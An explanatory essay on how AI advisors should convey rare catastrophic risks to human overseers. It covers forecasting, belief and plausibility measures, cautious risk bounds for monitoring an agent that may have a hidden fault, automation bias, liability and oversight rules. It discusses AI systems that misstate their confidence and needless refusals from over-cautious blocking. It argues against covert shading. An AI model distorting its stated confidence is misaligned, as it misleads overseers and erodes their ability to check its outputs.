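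Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a guess isn't a justification. They accept that companies may find such forecasts useful, and that governments can use forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs.

Forecasters reply that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) compares policymakers to someone at a road crossing, who must either cross or wait. If a $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent a pandemic costing $1 trillion, a government that rejects the programme is acting as if the chance of that pandemic were below 1%.

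This argument shows that a decision implies a limit on the probability, but not that anyone knows the probability. A limit may be all the overseer needs. Both tournament medians lead to the same decision if the action threshold is 0.1%, but they lead to opposite decisions if it is 1%, and then it matters a great deal which is right.

Numbers also make disagreements easier to examine. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worrier sees an 80% chance of the attack and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%. The two now know which event would bring their views closer together. The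 figures also show that the sceptic's estimates are inconsistent, which Hickman doesn't mention. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, puts the total risk at one in 100,000 or more, at least ten times the sceptic's estimate.

Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, also values that estimates change with new evidence. The site's users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. But that question had a close deadline and constant news, so this example is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are accurate.

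Narayanan and Kapoor make their own forecast when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting below their essay asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

### Belief and Plausibility

A probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, notes that the chance of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin you suspect is biased without knowing which way. Alexander sees no problem in this, because anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask. But many people don't know they need to ask. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes television viewers who hear a strategist give a 50% chance of AI destroying humanity and take it for a measurement.

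*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two more measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

| Measure | Calculation | Chance of a star |
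|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1 known star among 6 faces | 17% |
| Probability | 1 star among the 3 faces seen | 33% |
| Plausibility | 4 of the 6 faces could have a star | 67% |

The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three hidden faces. If you turn one over and find a star, Belief rises to 33%. If you find a blank, Plausibility falls to 50%. Once you have seen every face, all three measures are equal. The probability of 33% is based on the assumption that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. If each hidden face had a 50% chance of having a star, the probability would be 42%. Belief and Plausibility don't depend on any such assumption.

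For AI risks, Lohn would have experts divide 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability is then the evidence for, divided by the evidence for and against together. Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The two groups could hold exactly the same Belief:

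| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for (Belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Evidence against | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |

These figures are hypothetical, and the groups' actual views probably differed in Belief too. They show how a 250-fold disagreement could come entirely from how much evidence each group sees against a catastrophe. When ignorance is high, a small change in that evidence can also change the probability a lot. If the concerned group's evidence against fell from 0.15% to 0.05%, its probability would rise from 25% to 50%.

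Lohn's measures don't determine whether to act. If the threshold for action is 1%, both groups' Belief is too low to justify acting, but their Plausibility is high enough. As with a wide range, the gap between the two measures is mainly a reason to look for more evidence first, if there is time.

Combining experts' estimates is harder still. In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each adds evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the rest is evidence against, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives a combined Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule instead treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. An advisor that reported only the combined figure would hide the choice that produced it. Lohn acknowledges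 this problem, and also that experts have had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief.

### Separating scenarios from probabilities

All these methods start from a known outcome, such as a star or human extinction. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with disasters that nobody has imagined. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies only on past events leaves out the last two groups and underestimates the total risk.

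Their model for a better process is a US government exercise for insurers. The government described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. Insurers then had to estimate their losses. No such attack had ever happened, but the details let them calculate losses for a definite event.

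Carpenter and colleagues would do this routinely for AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. The underwriters also keep track of real events and update their estimates of those.
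4. The agency combines the estimates into a total.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes a new story and starts again.

A scenario with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of $500 billion adds $50 million a year to the expected loss. Having separate groups invent the scenarios and estimate their probabilities keeps people from deciding how likely their own frightening story is.

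The insurers' exercise is only a partial precedent because it dealt mainly with losses, and probabilities are harder to estimate. Details make a scenario's losses easier to estimate, but they also make that exact scenario extremely unlikely, since an attacker could choose any city and any day. The underwriters therefore need to estimate the probability of a class of similar events, without counting the same event under two scenarios.

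There is also nothing to check the underwriters' answers against. Carpenter and colleagues treat the errors in these answers as random and averaging out to zero, which makes the total less precise but not systematically wrong. The errors won't average out if the underwriters share fears or complacency. Carpenter and colleagues discuss one such danger, "hyperanxiety", in which underwriters greatly overestimate an event so terrible that it would lead a regulator to halt AI. They also warn that analysts who have imagined many disasters may become overconfident about the ones they haven't imagined.

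### Averages and cautious bounds

When experts have several theories about a danger, they usually average the theories' risk estimates, giving more weight to the more credible ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose using the highest estimate among the plausible theories instead. If one of those theories is correct, the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one, though the average could be. They propose this for software that blocks an AI agent's dangerous actions, but an AI advisor could also give the highest estimate to a human overseer.

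This invented example has three hypotheses about an AI agent. Each hypothesis has a weight that combines how credible it was at the start with how well it has fit the evidence since.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Risk of harm per action | Harmful actions in 1,000 | Needless refusals if the overseer blocks all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the agent is reliable | 70% | 0.1% | 1 | 999 |
| B: it makes occasional errors | 25% | 1% | 10 | 990 |
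| C: it has a hidden fault | 5% | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| Weighted average | | 1.3% | 13 | 987 |

The cautious bound is the highest risk among the hypotheses that have enough weight. When the hypotheses are ranked from most to least weight, each one has enough if its weight is at least a chosen fraction, α, of the combined weight of itself and those above it. If α is 3%, hypothesis C stays, because its weight of 5% is more than 3% of the total, and the bound is 20%. If α is 10%, C drops out and the bound is 1%, which is less cautious than the average.

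Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds with a chosen level of confidence if α is below the acceptable chance of failure multiplied by the true hypothesis's starting weight. With three equally credible hypotheses at the start and a 10% acceptable chance of failure, α must be below 3.3%, so the overseer would have to use the 20% bound. The proof also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list, so it doesn't cover a danger nobody has thought of.

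#### The price in false alarms

An overseer who blocks any action with a risk above 5% would allow all 1,000 actions if they used the average of 1.3%, and block them all if they used the bound of 20%. Blocking them all would prevent 13 harmful actions on average and cause 987 needless refusals. A 5% threshold treats one harmful action as equal to 19 needless refusals, so preventing 13 harmful actions would justify only about 250 needless refusals. Blocking everything would be worthwhile only if C deserved a weight of about 24% instead of 5%. The best reason to use the cautious bound is therefore a suspicion that the weights are badly wrong.

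The actual result won't match the average, because only one hypothesis is true. There is a 95% chance that A or B is true, in which case at least 990 of the 1,000 refusals will be needless, and a 5% chance that C is true, in which case the refusals will prevent 200 harmful actions.

Evidence can lower the bound. If the overseer allowed 20 actions and none did harm, C's weight would fall below 0.1%, and with α at 3% the bound would drop to 1%. For a catastrophe, nobody can safely run those 20 trials, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as tests in which the agent can't do real damage.

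Bengio and colleagues tested their rules in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a set limit caused an explosion that ended the game. With a low α, the cautious rule rejected almost every option, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a high α, it usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous options. With values in between, it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a rule that used the true risks led to frequent explosions when it allowed any option with a risk of up to 10%, because the risk added up over as many as 25 turns. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an unsolved problem.

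An advisor can report both the average and the bound. In the example, it could give the average of 1.3%, the share of this that comes from hypothesis C (three-quarters), and the 20% risk if C is true. It should add that the weights are judgements, not measurements. The overseer could then ask for a test of C instead of arguing about the 1.3%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates similarly prefers to show the whole range of estimates, because when estimates differ by factors of ten or more, their average can mislead.

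### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Even a tiny probability of a large enough loss can outweigh everything else. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate for the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $600 million. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of creating a "strangelet", a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. By this reasoning, that suggestion alone might have been enough to ban the accelerators. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, because anyone could win any argument by threatening a big enough disaster.

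Ignoring small probabilities is also hard to justify. Most people would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people, and so on. After a million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is about 0.005%, although every step looked like an improvement. Someone who rejects the final gamble because its probability is so small has to say which step was wrong.

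One reply is to cap how bad extinction is assumed to be. People accept some risk of death in exchange for other things, so death can't be infinitely bad. But the answer then depends heavily on the cap chosen.

Phillips-Robins relies more on the Bayesian reply that extravagant claims deserve less trust. Suppose the effects of one kind of programme follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 lives saved, and the typical error in a claim is as large as the claim itself. If a programme is claimed to save 10 lives, we should then expect it to save 5. If it is claimed to save 1,000, we should expect only 0.1, because a claim so far outside normal experience is almost certainly a mistake.

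That calculation depends on a bell curve, on which extreme effects practically never happen. Phillips-Robins notes that pandemic deaths follow a power law, in which the few worst events account for most of the total. Under a power law, a claim about millions of deaths is much less surprising and should be discounted much less. The reply therefore works better against a stranger's threat than against a pandemic warning.

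Extreme caution can also be a reason to avoid both acting and not acting. Phillips-Robins describes a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions. A regulator who always avoided the worst possible outcome would reject the drug. AI might destroy humanity or cure its worst diseases, so both building it and banning it could lead to a terrible outcome. Phillips-Robins recommends that agencies calculate costs and benefits as usual, but also give a convincing explanation in words whenever the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

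Many warnings that people dismiss as Pascal's mugging involve much larger probabilities. The forecasters' median of 0.38%, for example, is nearly 4,000 times as large as one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor also invoke Pascal, but they mainly object that the estimates have no sound basis, which would be just as serious a problem if the estimate were 10%.

### Why people hesitate to warn

Someone who warns of an unlikely disaster will probably look wrong afterwards, even if the warning was right. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, on how this affects people's willingness to speak up. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend a $10 billion vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never came. On a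 scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know their names and 5.25 if they would be anonymous. Their concern about blame averaged 4.12 if named and 2.90 if anonymous.

The difference in willingness is modest, and even the public group leaned slightly towards warning. The decisions were also imaginary, so the effect could be larger or smaller when a real career is at stake. But the concern is realistic, because in another of the studies people considered a warning less justified if the disaster didn't happen, and judges and lawyers made the same mistake. A company that builds an AI advisor faces similar blame for false alarms, and could avoid it by setting the threshold for warnings so high that the advisor rarely mentions unlikely disasters.

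Anonymity removes some of the fear but makes the warner's record harder to check. Stating the probability may be a better remedy where a record matters. When the disaster didn't happen, participants found the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had included the disaster's probability.

#### Judging a warner afterwards

David Rode of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), observes that people can only see an apocalyptic forecast fail, since nobody would be left to see it come true. It would be unfair to count each failure as an error, but a warner whose forecasts could never count as wrong would have no reason to be careful. For disasters that people would survive, we can calculate how much it should count each time the disaster doesn't happen. Suppose you think it equally likely that a warner's 5% estimates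 are accurate and that the true risk is only 0.1%. Suppose also that the warnings concern separate dangers and that nobody takes precautions that could prevent them.

| Warnings, none followed by a disaster | Chance of this if the risk is 5% | Chance of this if the risk is 0.1% | Chance that the warner is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% | 49% |
| 20 | 36% | 98% | 27% |
| 60 | 5% | 94% | 5% |

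Overseers should barely change their judgement of a warner after one predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, but they should change it a lot after sixty. Few people will ever issue sixty warnings of separate global catastrophes, so a fair judgement has to rest mostly on what the warner knew and wrote down at the time, including the evidence, the time horizon, the cost of the recommended precaution and any earlier signs the warner expected to see. If those signs don't appear, their absence counts against the warning long before the deadline.

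It can also be reasonable for one person to give a warning and for another to ignore it. A comment on the forum post *How much should the ideal person cry wolf?* imagines a shepherd who would lose 100 times as much from a wolf as from a false alarm, while the neighbours would lose only 10 times as much. At a 5% risk, the shepherd should call for help and the neighbours should stay at home, even though the shepherd has not misled them and they have judged the shepherd correctly.

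## Keeping the decision with the human

Clinicians dismiss some alerts that turn out to be right, and people tend to misjudge small probabilities even when they read them correctly. A designer who knows this may want the advisor to show a higher or lower number than it calculated. That could improve some decisions, but it would also take part of the decision away from the overseer.

### Should an advisor change its numbers?

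Two experiments have found benefits from AIs that misstate their confidence, one by overstating it and the other by understating it. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw advice from a simulated AI (really the average answer of earlier participants) and could then change their answer. The researchers built a statistical model of how people use such advice, then used it to search for the most helpful distortion, which turned out to be making the advice sound more confident than it was. When they tested this on new participants in Britain, final answers were about 5 percentage points more accurate than with the original advice.

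The likely reason is that the advice was more accurate than the participants. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while participants on their own were right 64% to 73% of the time, so following it more often improved their answers. Exaggeration could do harm when the overseer knows something the AI doesn't, as a nurse who has just seen the patient often does. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

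The opposite distortion, underconfidence, helped in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preregistered experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in photographs were cancerous. They practised first with the correct answers, then with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of which were at least 90% or at most 10%. A third saw only the AI's answers.

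Only the first group became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from about 25 percentage points to 20. The novices had been right only about 70% of the time but had often given probabilities near 0% or 100%, and the cautious AI set them a better example. They seem to have become less sure of all their judgments, without learning which cells were harder to judge. Their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did.

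Neither result concerns rare events, since half of the blood cells were cancerous and Vodrahalli and colleagues used ordinary questions with two possible answers. Exaggerated confidence could weaken a warning about a rare event, because the AI is usually confident that nothing will happen. One setting of Vodrahalli and colleagues' formula multiplies the odds of the more likely answer by about 2.7. If an advisor put a patient's risk of sepsis at 2%, this setting would raise the odds of no sepsis from 49:1 to about 133:1, and the screen would show a risk of 0.7%.

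#### The case for shading and the case against

A designer could instead have the advisor report a higher risk than it estimates. Suppose a nurse should examine any patient whose risk is above 2%, but years of false alarms have taught the nurse to halve every number. If the advisor honestly reports a 3% risk, the nurse treats it as 1.5% and doesn't examine the patient. Doubling the reported number to 6% would get the patient examined. But other overseers may interpret the numbers differently, and the nurse may discover that the advisor inflates them.

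| Overseer and display | True risk | Risk shown | Treated as | Examines the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse who halves the numbers, honest display | 3% | 3% | 1.5% | No |
| Same nurse, doubled display | 3% | 6% | 3% | Yes |
| Colleague who believes the numbers, doubled display | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% | Yes, needlessly |
| First nurse after learning of the doubling | 3% | 6% | 1.5% | No |

Once the nurse knows that the advisor doubles its numbers, the advisor would have to quadruple them to get the same response, and that would work only until the nurse found out.

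Shading also makes the advisor very hard to check. If 3 of every 100 patients with a displayed risk of 6% develop sepsis, a hospital can't tell whether the designers doubled the numbers on purpose or the model is badly calibrated. Its engineers may remove the doubling because they think it's an error. Shading also hides the real estimate from others who need it, such as a doctor considering a riskier treatment.

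Doubling every number on the display has the same effect on a colleague who believes it as secretly halving the action threshold from 2% to 1%. The designers have decided how many needless examinations are acceptable to find one real case, and nobody on the ward can see that decision or object to it. The official in L'Aquila who turned "unlikely" into "no danger" understated the risk instead.

#### An honest number with open emphasis

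A better course is to show the actual estimate and be open about how it is emphasized. A ward could agree that risks above 2% will interrupt the nurse while smaller ones wait in a list, and the screen could state that rule. Interruptions made a large difference to clinicians' response in the Vanderbilt trial. An interruption doesn't depend on anyone believing a false number, so unlike the doubling, it still works on someone who knows why it is there, although overuse can weaken its effect.

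Emphasis can also mislead, for instance if a display shows the relative risk in large red type and the absolute risk on another screen. The designers should be as open about which figures they put first as about colours and sounds, and should avoid any choice they wouldn't want to explain to the nurse.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* takes a similar view of teaching. It rejects covert misreporting and recommends keeping the calibrated probability available alongside any altered version, which should have a stated purpose. A hospital could follow this advice by using a deliberately cautious display in training exercises and telling trainees about it. The experiment didn't test whether people would still benefit if they were told.

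### Automation bias

Even when an advisor reports a number honestly, overseers may defer to it instead of making the decision themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes two errors that automation bias can cause. People may follow incorrect advice, or they may fail to act because nothing prompted them to. The second error is especially dangerous with rare events, because the advisor flags almost no one.

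*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 pilot study, measured both errors among radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays.

| | Without AI | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist missed an abnormality | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% |
| Radiologist reported an abnormality that wasn't there | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% |

*The ranges cover different conditions in the study.*

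The images were probably harder than usual, since the radiologists raised many false alarms even without the AI. But the same radiologists made far more mistakes when the AI was wrong, so their lack of skill can't explain the difference.

Suppose the same miss rates applied to an advisor that catches 60% of cases. Even if the overseer caught every case the advisor flagged, they would miss 21% to 33% of the other 40%, or 8% to 13% of all cases. Working alone, they would miss less than 3%. The advisor would have to catch roughly 90% of cases to reduce total misses. Clinicians recognize early sepsis far less reliably than these radiologists recognized abnormalities, so a sepsis advisor could help at a much lower sensitivity. But a hospital can't tell whether the advisor helps until it knows how many cases its staff catch without it.

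Language models give people further reasons to trust a machine too much. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how citations, neat structure and a confident tone lead people to mistake polished writing for reliable content. People who lack the time or mental capacity to check an answer are also likely to accept it. In one of the paper's examples, lawyers submitted a court brief without realizing that a language model had invented six of the cases it cited.

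Those lawyers could have looked up the cases, but an overseer can't look up whether a patient's risk is really 3%, so a fluent paragraph supporting that figure may only make it harder to doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that people who let an AI think for them can lose the skill to do it themselves. A nurse who examines only flagged patients would get less practice at noticing the ones the advisor misses.

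### The fear of blame

An overseer who ignores a warning may have to defend that decision in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

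| What the mock jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the case involved no AI) | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often the AI's negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors were much harsher when the AI had been right. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and suspects that people think of AI as magic that never fails. He says learning about an AI's errors gives people more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

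For rare events, jurors most need to know how many of the advisor's warnings are false. If a sepsis alert has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 4%, a doctor receives 24 false alerts for every correct one, but a jury hears only about the correct one that the doctor did not act on. If the advisor displays and records "4 in 100" with each alert, jurors can see how often the alerts are false. The record could also count against the doctor. If the hospital's policy is to examine every patient with a risk above 2%, the record proves that the doctor should have examined this one.

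How the doctor used the AI also affects whether jurors blame the doctor. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports on a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 75% blamed the radiologist, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Jurors apparently gave credit for the extra effort. But a second reading takes time, and nobody can examine every patient twice when 24 of 25 alerts are false.

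Following an AI's advice looks legally safer than rejecting it. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged doctors who accepted or rejected an AI's advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who accept advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

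Real juries hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, so their verdicts could differ from these answers. But the fear of a lawsuit can change a doctor's behaviour even if the doctor would win. Suppose a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and a needed one does 24 units of good, which puts the action threshold at 1/25, or 4%. If being sued over a dismissed alert would feel like another 75 units of harm to the doctor, their own threshold drops to 1/100, or 1%. The doctor would then treat patients with risks between 1% and 4%, who would on average be better off untreated.

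### What the rules require

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight, was supposed to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days beforehand. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date will apply to many AI advisors in hospitals. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the changes.

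The European Commission's website lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A nurse with 30 seconds to respond to an alert could do only some of them.

| What the overseer must be able to do | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Only with earlier training, and rarely from a single alert |
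| Stay aware of automation bias | Possibly, but this may not change the decision |
| Interpret the output correctly | Yes, if the display explains what the number means |
| Disregard or override the output | Yes, but without time to find out whether it is wrong |
| Interrupt or stop the system | Yes, but this could also stop warnings about other patients |

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Awareness is also hard to enforce. A nurse with 12 patients may know about automation bias and still have no time to check the advisor's output.

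The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognizes people by features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. An inspector can check whether an organization has followed this rule. A hospital could adopt a similar rule for the most drastic responses to a suicide warning, such as forced admission, but waiting for two confirmations would be too slow for a first response to a sepsis alert.

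#### US guidance on decision-support software

The US exemption from device regulation depends partly on whether clinicians can review the basis of the software's advice. To make that possible, the FDA recommends telling them what the software is for, which data it uses, how its developers built it and how well it performed in studies. For each patient, the output should also show which data are missing or unexpected. The most useful information should come first, so that clinicians don't get too much at once.

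The exemption doesn't cover urgent decisions because a doctor in an emergency, unlike one planning an operation, doesn't have time to read all this. The FDA's examples suggest which decisions it considers urgent.

| What the software does | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
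| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Estimates the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Regulates it as a device |
| Detects a condition such as sepsis or stroke and sounds an alarm | Regulates it as a device |

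The FDA clearly regulates software that gives a four-hour sepsis warning. It might not regulate software that predicts 90-day suicide risk if the software met the other criteria, but the status of 7-day and 30-day predictions is less clear. The FDA also treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, although that example gives no time horizon.

This approach is more realistic than expecting a nurse to review an algorithm in 30 seconds, because it has the regulator check what the nurse can't. But the guidance isn't binding, and its list of what clinicians should see applies to software whose makers want to avoid regulation. The guidance has no such list for regulated sepsis alarms, whose users have the least time to work out what an alert means.

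#### AI developers' own rules

Some AI companies have published rules that forbid their models to distort the truth. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them not to convey more or less confidence than they have. They may choose what to emphasize but must not mislead people. It also suggests a test like the one above for designers: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis.

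These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave. They don't entitle an overseer to see any particular information, and nobody can tell from a single warning whether a model has followed them. An honest model can also be wrong. A hospital that buys an honest model could still put the model's numbers through software that doubles them, so it needs its own rule against shading the numbers.

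### Oversight with only seconds to decide

Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. To intervene well, an overseer has to recognize that something is wrong and be able to change it. A nurse who has a few seconds to respond to an alert can change the outcome by closing it, but usually can't tell whether the alert is wrong.

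Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers that work at different speeds. Some people respond to individual outputs as they appear. Others look for patterns over days or weeks and can retrain the system or reorganize the work around it. Compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, much of the careful thinking about sepsis alerts can happen in the slower layers. Staff can choose the alert threshold and first response before the system goes live, and a senior doctor can review its performance every month.

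The slower review need not take more total time than the quick one. If a hospital gets 500 alerts a month and nurses spend 30 seconds on each, they spend about four hours in total. A senior doctor could use the same time to review 25 alerts for 10 minutes each. At a PPV of 4%, those 25 would include only about one real case, so the doctor should also review some patients who developed sepsis without an alert. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, and counting how often nurses clicked "override" doesn't measure that.

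A nurse can decide in a few seconds to go and look at a patient, and the harder decision about antibiotics can wait until after the visit. If the advisor instead prepared an antibiotic order that took effect unless the nurse cancelled it, a nurse too busy to respond would appear to have agreed.
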